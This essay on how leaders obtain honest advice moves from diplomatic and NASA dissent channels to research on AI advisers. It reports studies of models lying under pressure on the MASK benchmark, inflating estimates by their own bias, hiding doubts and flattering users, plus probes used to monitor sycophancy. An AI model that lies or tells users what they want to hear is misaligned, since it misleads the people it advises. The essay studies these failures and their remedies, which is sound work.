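The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats who disagree with a policy can use it to write to the department's leaders without their bosses' approval. The department promises them a reply and protection from punishment. The channel bypasses intermediaries who might drop a doubt, and it leaves a record that makes it harder for leaders to claim later that nobody told them.

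That April, Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, sent a dissent signed by 20 of his colleagues, protesting that Washington was ignoring mass killings by the Pakistani army. The policy didn't change, and Blood lost his post. In 2017 about 1,000 officials signed a dissent against President Trump's ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries. The dissent became public, and Trump's press secretary said the officials should "either get with the program or they can go". Leaks give leaders reason to treat dissents as political attacks, and future dissenters reason to expect publicity.

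Dissenters are sometimes right. In July 2021, 23 officials at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. It fell in August. But most messages sent through the channel remain secret, and outsiders know mainly about those that leaked or whose warnings came true. They therefore can't tell how often the channel has changed a policy, or how often the dissenters were wrong.

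A written dissent can also reach the leader and still have little effect, as INR's did before the Iraq war.

Foam damaged the wing of the space shuttle Columbia at launch. During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers turned them down. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. NASA afterwards gave engineers and safety staff a line of authority separate from the managers responsible for schedules. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can now file a formal dissent, under a procedure NASA built around launch decisions. The two sides write down the facts they agree on and their reasons for disagreeing, then take them to the next level of management. The dissenter can keep appealing up to the head of the agency.

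In 1986 this would have given McDonald a way to take Thiokol's objections past Mulloy and Reinartz. In 2006, under the new system, doubts about a shuttle launch reached Michael Griffin, the head of NASA. The agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching Discovery until engineers had fixed a remaining foam problem. Griffin overruled them, and they didn't appeal because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and came back safely.

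One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, and the 22 missions NASA flew after Columbia without losing a crew don't prove that the procedure works. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. Even if the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three.

### When asking for doubts becomes a formality

Any of these methods can become a routine, as Ball's objections did under Johnson. A leader can collect written estimates and never read them, or hold a premortem after giving the order.

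Counting how often objections change a plan can help show whether a leader considers them seriously. Suppose that one serious objection in three should change a plan, at least in its details. The chance that ten in a row would all deserve rejection is then (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2 per cent. A leader who has rejected ten in a row may have received unusually poor objections, but more likely he isn't considering them seriously, and his advisers have probably noticed.

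## Whether AI advisers say what they internally estimate

Companies train AI models partly on which answers people prefer, and people often prefer advisers who sound sure. This training may discourage a model from telling a leader that his plan will probably fail, even though the model, unlike a general or an aide, has no job to lose. Most AI advisers are *language models*, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which word comes next. Researchers can put the same question to a language model hundreds of times and inspect the calculations behind each answer, which historians could never do with McNamara.

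### What could count as a model's private assessment

Suppose a leader asks a model whether a landing will succeed, and it answers, "Yes, I'm 90 per cent sure." The 90 per cent is its *verbalised confidence*, the certainty it states in words or numbers. Researchers compare this with its *internal confidence*, which they can estimate in several ways.

One way to find a model's internal estimate is to look at its output probabilities. Before producing each word or part of a word, a model calculates a probability for everything that could come next. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, its internal confidence in "yes" is 60 per cent. But the probability that the next word is "yes" may be a poor guide to the probability that a landing will succeed. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had to make the probabilities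 from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, much less extreme before they matched how often its answers were right.

Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. Seven "yes" answers out of ten would suggest an estimate of 70 per cent. This fails when the model has learned something false, because it will repeat the mistake. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 99 trivia questions. One of them, DeepSeek Flash, got nine wrong, and on four of those it gave the same wrong answer in all three further attempts.

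Other researchers study a model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes as it processes a question. They train a *probe*, a simple program that predicts from these numbers whether the answer will be right. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer's accuracy, but not that the model uses it. The probe might only have learned to recognise questions about obscure subjects, which the model often gets wrong.

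Finally, researchers can ask a neutral question, one that doesn't favor any answer, and treat the model's reply as its internal estimate. But even such a question can be worded in different ways, and the wording may change the answer.

When researchers talk about a model's doubts, they mean that one of these measures is low or conflicts with the model's statements to the user. The model need not feel unsure, just as a weather program doesn't when it calculates a 30 per cent chance of rain. It also need not intend to hide anything, since it may never have been trained to report the information in its calculations.

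### How closely stated confidence follows internal confidence

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 publicly available models on ten tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On the eight tasks with fixed answer options, the researchers compared these ratings with the models' internal confidence, measured as the probability a model assigned to the option it chose. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135. A correlation that low means one measure accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the other. If a model rates one answer 9 and another 7, the user learns very little about which had the higher internal confidence.

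One reason is that many models gave nearly every answer a high confidence rating. An adviser who always says she is 90 per cent sure can't convey which judgements she doubts.

The ratings were less well calibrated in *instruction-tuned* models, which companies have trained further to follow instructions and answer users. Their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, compared with 19 for *base* models, which haven't had this training. Most people use instruction-tuned models, so they get the less reliable ratings. The further training may not explain the whole difference, though, because the base models received two worked examples and the instruction-tuned models received written instructions instead.

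Zhang and colleagues also put criticism, praise or irrelevant remarks before the question. All three raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its link with their internal confidence. Asking a model to report its internal probabilities didn't significantly improve the match between the two.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how much information about whether a model's answers are right can fail to reach the user. Cacioli tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 trivia questions. It answered 57 per cent correctly, but its stated confidence was near the maximum on 98 per cent. Researchers often judge how well a confidence measure separates right answers from wrong ones by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The model's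 stated confidence scored 55 per cent, while probes of its activations scored between 62 and 84 per cent.

Cacioli then tried to train the model to report its confidence better. His planned method failed because almost all its examples had high confidence, so the model never learned when to express doubt. When he added questions that the model usually got wrong, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones 77 per cent of the time. But it reported either 5 or 95 per cent confidence for almost every answer, and its accuracy on the trivia questions fell by 7.5 points. This second attempt wasn't part of his original plan, and he tested only one small model, so the experiment needs repeating.

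#### Does internal confidence affect what a model does?

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's internal confidence affects what it does or is only a pattern that researchers can detect. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four possible answers and then with a fifth option to decline. When it had to answer, it got 64 per cent right. When it could decline, it declined 57 per cent of the questions and got 69 per cent of the rest right. Its internal confidence in the first round was a much better predictor of which questions it would decline than their difficulty was.

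To test cause and effect, the researchers changed the activations of a larger Gemma model while it answered. They had first compared its activations on questions where it was much more confident in an answer than in declining with its activations on questions where that gap was smaller. Pushing the activations towards the smaller-gap, or low-confidence, pattern made the model decline 66.5 per cent of new questions, while pushing them the other way reduced this to 7 per cent. This is strong evidence that the pattern affects behaviour, but its effect on declining is less surprising because the researchers had partly defined the pattern by how likely the model was to decline.

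They also found that stated confidence helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after they accounted for output probabilities. Both measures seem to capture only part of an internal signal, so some of the mismatch that Zhang and colleagues found may come from the limits of output probabilities and not only from what the models reported.

Newer models may also report their confidence better. In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones 94 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet 5 and 96 per cent for DeepSeek Flash. But these figures rest on just 17 wrong answers between the two models. Meyer and colleagues also compared stated confidence with whether the answers were correct, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared it with internal confidence.

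The wording of the request still mattered. When the researchers kept the answer fixed and asked about confidence in different but equivalent words, the model's confidence crossed an 80 per cent threshold for 4 to 9 per cent of answers. A leader who acted only on answers above 80 per cent would sometimes change his decision because of the wording. In a separate test, DeepSeek Flash made 100 claims about people's lives. Its average confidence was 92 per cent for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83 per cent for the five that Wikipedia contradicted. Someone who read only one of those false claims would still have thought the model was fairly sure.

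### Testing whether models contradict themselves under pressure

A model could report its confidence perfectly on trivia questions and still tell users something false when it has a reason to. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 1,500 examples.

1. The researchers choose a fact that they can check, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. (It was 11.4 per cent.)
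2. They ask the model about it three times without pressure. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's "belief".
3. Separately, they give it a *pressure prompt*, which creates a reason to say something false. It might ask for a press statement on behalf of a politician who claims to have almost ended poverty.
4. Another language model reads the replies and records which answer, if any, each one commits to.
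5. A program compares the two. If the reply under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie.

The test measures honesty separately from accuracy. A model that puts the poverty rate at 3 per cent both with and without pressure is wrong but honest. When the researchers checked 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic results 86 per cent of the time.

In a 2025 test, leading models lied on between 27 per cent of examples (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63 per cent (Grok 2). Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest. When researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had been playing, whether its reply was true, its answers matched the test's result 84 per cent of the time.

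MASK has no category for many of the things human advisers do, such as lying by omission, and it counts a vague reply as evasion rather than a lie. An adviser who privately gives a plan a 30 per cent chance but says it "could work" would pass. The usual honesty score is 100 per cent minus the percentage of lies, so a model that lies on 30 examples out of 100 scores 70, whether it tells the truth on the other 70 or tells the truth on 40 and evades 30. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The MASK Benchmark* thought evasion was "not obviously dishonest (nor honest)", which seems reasonable for a press statement but less so for a leader's adviser, whose job is to tell him what she thinks.

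Many of the prompts also ask the model to help the user deceive someone else. A model that writes a false press statement on request is following the user's instructions, so its score doesn't measure how often it would mislead the user.

Scores in later tests varied between models. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports high scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored 53.6 per cent, and 81.2 per cent when the researchers changed its activations as it answered. Low scores therefore don't seem inevitable. More capable models have since replaced most of those tested. Small gaps between the scores mean little, because different teams may have run the test differently.

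### How much a biased adviser can credibly say

The MASK prompts give a model a reason to lie but don't quantify the gain. In their 1982 analysis of cheap talk, the economists Crawford and Sobel worked out what happens when an adviser's wishes differ from the decision maker's by a known amount.

Suppose an adviser knows a plan's chance of success, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The leader wants to estimate it as accurately as possible. The adviser wants the leader's estimate to be higher than the truth by *b*, perhaps because she wants the plan to get a little more money than it deserves. For each of them, the harm grows with the square of the distance between the leader's estimate and the one they want, so twice the distance is four times as bad.

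If the leader believed every number the adviser gave him, she would add *b* to the true one. Knowing this, he would subtract *b*. But then she would do better to add 2*b*, so he would have to subtract more, and so on. He therefore can't rely on any exact number she gives him. She can still give him a rough idea by telling him which of a few intervals contains the true value, if the intervals are wide enough that she would never prefer to name the wrong one.

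Take two neighbouring intervals that meet at the point *t*. The lower one has length *x* and the upper one length *y*. Since every value is equally likely, the leader's best estimate is the middle of whichever interval she names, either *t* − *x*/2 or *t* + *y*/2. An adviser who knows that the true value is exactly *t* wants him to estimate *t* + *b*. She must have no preference between the two messages, since otherwise an adviser with a value just to one side of *t* would name the wrong interval. So *t* + *b* has to be halfway between his two estimates:

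*t* + *b* = *t* + (*y* − *x*)/4, which gives *y* = *x* + 4*b*

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* intervals and the first has length *L*, their lengths have to add up to 1:

*N* × *L* + 2*b* × *N* × (*N* − 1) = 1

Now let *b* be 0.08, so the adviser wants the leader's estimate to be 8 percentage points too high. Each interval is then 0.32 longer than the last. With three intervals, 3*L* + 0.96 = 1, so *L* is about 0.013 and the others are about 0.333 and 0.653. Three is the most she can use, because with four the differences alone would add up to 1.92.

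| True chance of success | Length of interval | Leader's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.3% | 0.013 | 0.7% |
| 1.3 to 34.7% | 0.333 | 18% |
| 34.7 to 100% | 0.653 | 67% |

If the true chance is 30 per cent, this adviser can credibly convey only that it is in the middle interval, and the leader will estimate 18 per cent. If it is 35 per cent, he will estimate 67 per cent. A fairly small difference in what they want keeps most of the information from reaching him. There is also always a worse equilibrium, in which he ignores her completely.

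Vague language may therefore be the best that a sceptical leader can get from a biased adviser. It also leaves the adviser worse off than if she could commit to telling the exact truth. With three intervals, the leader's estimate typically misses the one she wants by about 18 points, compared with 8 if she could make that commitment.

### Eight models that added their bias to the truth

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put language models in the adviser's position. They told each model the true value, its own bias and how both sides would be scored, then asked it to send one short message. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with biases from 0 to 0.12.

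The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias instead of giving an interval. If the true value was 0.30 and the bias 0.08, a typical message was "0.38". With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the numbers were within 0.002 of the true value plus the bias. Telling a model to maximise its own score, or that honesty was important, made almost no difference.

An exaggerated estimate can mislead a leader who doesn't know how much it is exaggerated. Suppose he approves plans with at least a 35 per cent chance of success, and the model adds 8 points to a plan's true chance of 30 per cent, giving 38. If he knows about the 8 points, he subtracts them and rejects the plan, as he would have done with an accurate estimate. If he doesn't know, he approves it. He would make the same mistake with every plan whose true chance was at least 27 but below 35 per cent.

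A leader who only suspects a bias can also make the wrong decision. If he thinks the model is equally likely to add 8 points or nothing, his best estimate after hearing 38 per cent is 34, so he rejects the plan, which is a mistake if the model added nothing.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that the messages revealed nearly everything, but they measured this with a statistical program trained on many messages paired with the true values, so it could learn how much to subtract. Leaders rarely have such a record for their human advisers, and someone who consults a company's chatbot once has even less information.

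The word "truthful" in the paper's title is therefore an overstatement. A message of "0.38" is false if it was meant to report a true value of 0.30. But many of the messages were only numbers, so the model may have been giving the estimate it wanted the listener to adopt, and a person who received the message couldn't tell which was meant.

The newer models could produce something like the Crawford-Sobel intervals when the researchers told them how many to use. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent, while the four older models almost never did. When the researchers gave an impossible number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes stated the correct ones instead, but GPT-5.5 almost never did, so it might just have been following the hint.

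These models might still be vague in situations where vagueness raises their scores. The experiment didn't test this, because its listener had already learned to correct for the bias, and being vague would have lowered the models' scores. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say they would next test the models where vagueness is rewarded.

### Giving way to a user who is wrong

A model can also shift its answer towards what the user already thinks. This is one form of *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering someone more than the evidence supports. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change in the answer caused by the user stating a belief, so a model that would have given the same answer anyway isn't being sycophantic when it agrees. Researchers test for this by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion.

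The definition has a weakness, because a user's opinion can be good evidence. Suppose a model's calculations give answer A a 70 per cent chance of being right and answer B 30 per cent. The user, who is right about such questions 80 per cent of the time, says B. The odds of A to B become 0.7 × 0.2 to 0.3 × 0.8, and A's chance falls to 37 per cent, so the model should change its answer. To show that a model is deferring to the user rather than learning from them, researchers need questions the model can already answer and users who offer no new information.

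*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) examines models that change a correct answer to an incorrect one under pressure from the user. Lund also had the right answer before he put on his management hat. The researchers train probes to find where in the model this switch can be detected, then change the activations there to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Probes can detect sycophantic agreement quite reliably. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested them on Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, using questions of fact and questions of opinion. Given one sycophantic answer and one other answer, a probe could identify the sycophantic one more than 90 per cent of the time on the kind of question it was trained on. A probe trained on one kind worked almost as well on the other in Gemma but much worse in Llama, so a monitor built for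 one model or situation may fail in another.

These results don't prove that a model still represents the right answer while it agrees with the user, because a probe might only detect that it is agreeing. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) comes closer by studying *reasoning models*, which write out their thinking before they answer. At the end of each sentence of this thinking, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer relative to the wrong one the user had suggested. Probes could predict this ratio from the model's activations, so they could track how far the model was leaning towards the user as it reasoned. The researchers suspect that the model is suppressing the right answer, but that is their interpretation of the pattern.

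### Does written reasoning reveal the doubt?

A model's written reasoning can reveal doubts that someone reading only its answer would miss. For example, the model might write in its reasoning that the user has probably got the date wrong, then agree with him in its answer.

But the reasoning is also text that the model has learned to produce, and it may not mention everything that affects the answer. *Sycophantic Anchors* compared its probes with a simple search for the word "user" in the written reasoning. The search identified sycophancy only 50 to 56 per cent of the time, about as well as guessing. A careful person might do much better than such a crude search, but the result suggests that a model can lean towards a user's mistake without any obvious sign in the text.

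A doubt in a model's written reasoning is good evidence that the answer has left something out. Like an adviser's silence, the absence of doubts in the reasoning is reassuring only if doubts are usually expressed. Nobody knows how often a model's doubts appear in its reasoning, and the rate probably varies between models. Users often can't check the reasoning anyway because, as Ren and colleagues point out, it may be censored or unavailable.

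Users can avoid giving the model an opinion to agree with by asking whether a plan will work before saying that they like it. This removes one reason for a misleading answer, in the same way that leaders can get franker advice by hiding their views from their staff. Users still won't know about any bias from the model's training or the company that built it.

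## How people decide when an AI advises them

An AI model that favours the user's own view does harm only if it affects what the user decides. Several thousand people have taken part in experiments on this, and the results seem to conflict. In some, agreeable AI advice made people surer of themselves and less willing to admit fault. In others, it moved them away from their initial views or made no clear difference to their decisions.

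### Models that take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models approve of what users have done or plan to do. On general requests for advice, human replies that took a clear position approved 39 per cent of the time. The models approved about 87 per cent of the time, if the reported 48 per cent difference is in percentage points, as it appears to be. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

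They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those whose model took their side were about one point more convinced that they were in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, than those whose model disapproved. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again.

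These experiments had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Cheng and colleagues gave the example of a user who writes "I think X. What should I do?" If the model goes straight to suggestions, it seems to accept X. Without a neutral group, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the agreeable model making people stubborn and how much from the disapproving one making them sorry.

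### True examples that teach nothing

A model can also make people overconfident through its selection of information, even when all of it is true. Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). Their 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants made a guess, rated their confidence in it and got another sequence from an AI model.

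Suppose a participant guesses "even numbers that go up by two", and the model picks 8-10-12 because it fits her guess. The sequence also fits the real rule, so it doesn't help her tell which rule is right. But she may mistakenly assume that the model picked it at random from all the sequences the rule allows. The real rule allows any three even numbers up to 20, which makes 1,000 sequences, and only eight of them go up by two each time. On her assumption, the model would therefore be 125 times as likely to pick a sequence that goes up by two if her guess were right than if the real rule were. If she began by thinking the two rules equally likely, this one example would make her more than 99 per cent sure of the wrong one.

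| How the model chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To conflict with the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

By default, GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as a model told to confirm people's guesses. But every group used an AI, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better alone. The stakes were also low, since participants earned $1.10 and typically finished in about five minutes.

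A leader could face the same problem if he tells a model that he expects a landing to succeed and then asks for historical examples. He might get a list of real landings that all succeeded.

### Agreeable advice that still changed people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared people who used an AI with people who didn't. Each of the 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away, chatted with an ordinary AI model for a few minutes, or chatted with a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

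The ordinary model was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, yet it moved people away from their leanings. Without AI, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart. Chatting with the model narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. It also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the gap would widen.

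Conlon and Schwardmann think the model's advice included points people had neglected. Suppose a leader favours a plan and has already thought of three reasons for it. A model lists the same three reasons and two objections he hadn't considered. Most of these points support the plan, but the only new ones are against it.

The more sycophantic version had no significant effect on the gap. It increased people's certainty more than the ordinary model did, but seemed to improve their accuracy less. So flattery did affect participants, but at the ordinary model's level, the useful information outweighed it.

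Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, added human advisers to the comparison. Participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. They discussed the decision with ChatGPT or another participant, or made it alone. ChatGPT approved of the person's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, and human advisers in 47 per cent. Maier and colleagues point out that Cheng and colleagues' human replies came mostly from Reddit, where people like to argue. Their own human advisers were ordinary participants, and the models were still much more agreeable.

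People found ChatGPT more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations did not clearly differ. They gave an average of £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. But the study was too small to rule out an effect, and its results are compatible with AI advice cutting the average donation by as much as £10.

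When the researchers simply asked the model how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It is reasonable to adjust a suggested donation to what the giver wants, but if a model similarly adjusted its estimate of whether a landing will succeed, it would be repeating the leader's opinion to him.

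### Why the results differ

| Study | Compared with | Decision | Effect of agreeable AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | An AI that disapproved | What to do about a personal conflict | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends |
| Batista and Griffiths | An AI that gave random examples | Which rule produced some numbers | Fewer correct answers, more confidence |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No advice | 30 mostly economic choices | Choices moved away from first leanings |
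| Maier and colleagues | A human adviser, or no advice | How much to donate | No clear change |

Much of the conflict between studies could come from what they compare the AI with. Suppose a leader who consults nobody gives his plan a 70 per cent chance of success. An agreeable AI mentions a few problems and he lowers it to 66. A blunt adviser would have brought him down to 45. A researcher who compares the AI with no advice will find that it reduced his overconfidence by 4 points, while one who compares it with the blunt adviser will find that it left him 21 points too high. Both would be right, so a leader should ask what the AI is replacing. It may help him if he would otherwise have decided alone, but harm him if it replaces an adviser who would have told him the plan was bad.

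The tasks also differed in how much the model could add. In the number puzzle, a model that only confirmed guesses gave people nothing new. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the model could point out things people had overlooked. In a personal conflict, the model gets only the user's side, and Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A leader who describes his own plan to a model is in a similar position, because the model may never receive the reports that contradict him.

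Finally, the studies measured different outcomes, and people can become more certain even as their choices improve. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants moved away from their first leanings but also became more certain of their final choices. Extra certainty can itself do harm if it leads a leader to stop consulting other people.

None of these participants had made promises to voters or risked their careers on the answer. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions tied to people's identity or ego.

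### How training on approval rewards agreement

Companies train a model on people's ratings of its replies, and users rate a reply when they read it, long before they know whether it was right. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80 per cent of replies that support their plans and 60 per cent of replies that question them. Training makes highly rated kinds of reply more common, so the model will increasingly support users' plans, including bad ones. The user is like the boss in Prendergast's model, who can judge an employee's answer only by comparing it with his own opinion.

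On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In early May, it said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

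Some of OpenAI's testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had favourable numbers that suggested users who tried the model liked it, and it had no specific test for sycophancy, so it went ahead. Like Boisjoly on the night before the Challenger launch, the testers had a concern that they couldn't quantify.

Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to fix sycophancy, because users prefer agreeable models. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that this preference has a limit, since their participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The findings are compatible, because people may prefer agreement to disapproval and still dislike gushing. If so, market pressure might keep models about as agreeable as they are now, which could still be too agreeable for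 a leader who needs to hear doubts.

### What people infer from a model's wording

Users may not be able to tell from a model's answers whether it is right, even when its internal confidence is a fairly good guide. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations gave the right one a higher rating only 59 to 60 per cent of the time, little better than guessing.

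Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is the confidence heuristic, except that people respond to length instead of tone. AI models are often wordy. In Maier and colleagues' study, ChatGPT wrote about 525 words per conversation, while human advisers wrote about 65.

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models begin some answers with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They then looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. People were better at judging these answers, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

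Most participants in the study knew little about the subjects, so when they realised that an answer was doubtful, they had nothing better to replace it with. A leader warned that an answer is uncertain can usually ask a specialist or delay the decision, so clear warnings might help him more than they helped these participants. The models in the study are also old now, and newer ones may express their confidence differently.

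### How AI advisers compare with human ones

Some leaders already consult chatbots. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, said he often used them for a second opinion. Earlier that year, New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked which podcasts he should appear on. Neither example shows that a chatbot has changed an important decision.

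In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of Nvidia, the chip maker. Some then discussed the forecast with colleagues, while others consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse. The experiment covered only Nvidia, and the extra optimism might have harmed accuracy less with another company.

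An AI model has no career to protect, so it can't fall into Thomson's effectiveness trap or fear being fired like Kruse. But its training can reward agreement, and people may not suspect this because a machine seems to have nothing to gain. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called agreeable models "objective" or "fair", and those who thought their adviser was objective were more influenced by its agreement.

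It's unclear whether people trust AI advice more than human advice. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants read the same replies with different labels. They trusted the replies more when they thought a person had written them, but the label didn't change how much agreement influenced them. Maier and colleagues' participants trusted the AI more, perhaps because it gave fuller answers than the human advisers did.

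A leader could ask a model about the same plan in two separate conversations, describing it as his favourite in the first and as a proposal he dislikes in the second. If the model gives the plan a 65 per cent chance of success the first time and 40 per cent the second, his apparent preference probably accounts for much of the difference. A president can't test an adviser like Caine this way, because Caine would remember the first conversation and would always know what the president wants.

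It's also much easier to score a model than a human adviser, who makes few comparable forecasts. If a model made 1,000 forecasts with 90 per cent confidence, a leader could estimate how often such forecasts come true to within about two percentage points. The forecasts would have to concern events that weren't in the model's training data, or it might only be repeating what it had learned. Companies also change their models. A good record from early April 2025 would have been a poor guide to GPT-4o after the update.

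Consulting many copies of one model adds much less than consulting many people. If five advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 84 per cent of the time. If the five are instead copies of one model that all make the same mistakes, their unanimous answer will still be right only 70 per cent of the time.

A model's errors are more dangerous when many governments use it. Suppose 50 leaders ask their own advisers about similar plans, and each adviser has a 10 per cent chance of being badly wrong. On average, five leaders get bad advice. If all 50 instead use one model with the same error rate, the average is still five, but there is a 10 per cent chance that they all get bad advice at once. In a crisis, two rival governments might both ask the model whether the other will back down. If it overestimates how likely that is, both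 could decide to stand firm.

AI may also change what human advisers say. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) analyses an adviser who expects her client to consult an AI as well and can predict its answer. Suppose she gives a leader's plan a 30 per cent chance of success and expects the AI to give it 50. If the leader will average the two estimates, she can bring him to 30 by saying 10. She would be understating her confidence to correct his view, but if he doesn't consult the AI after all, he'll think the plan has only a 10 per cent chance.

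### Remedies specific to AI

*Calibration training* teaches a model to state probabilities that match how often it is right. Developers could train it on the Brier score, which rewards honest probabilities. Cacioli's experiment suggests that calibration training can work but may make a model's answers less accurate. It also doesn't address which arguments the model chooses to present. A model could give a plan an honest 30 per cent chance and then list five reasons for it and one against. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of a model's arguments predicted its effect on people's choices better than its flattery or agreement did.

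Developers can also train models to report their own shortcomings. Joglekar and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After its main answer, a model wrote a separate "confession" about whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. The researchers rewarded the confession only for honesty, and an admission couldn't lower the reward for the main answer, a protection human advisers rarely get. The method should help most when a model's calculations contain a sign of a problem that its answer leaves out. It can't do much about sincere overconfidence, because the model then has no sign that its answer is wrong.

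Users can try neutral prompts without waiting for a company to act. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent models the same opening message with opposite leanings, the first reply was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a given point if that point supported the stated leaning. A leader who keeps his leaning out of the question should remove some of this bias, although the study didn't test messages with no leaning. This may be hard in practice, since a request to assess "our plan to liberate the island" already reveals what he thinks.

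The leader could ask for objections, but Batista and Griffiths' results suggest he would learn more from examples that weren't chosen for or against his plan. Examples that conflicted with people's guesses made them less confident, but random examples helped more of them find the rule. So the leader could ask for every comparable landing since 1940 and how each one ended, rather than only the successes or only the failures. He would then see how often such landings succeed, and his staff could check whether the list was complete.

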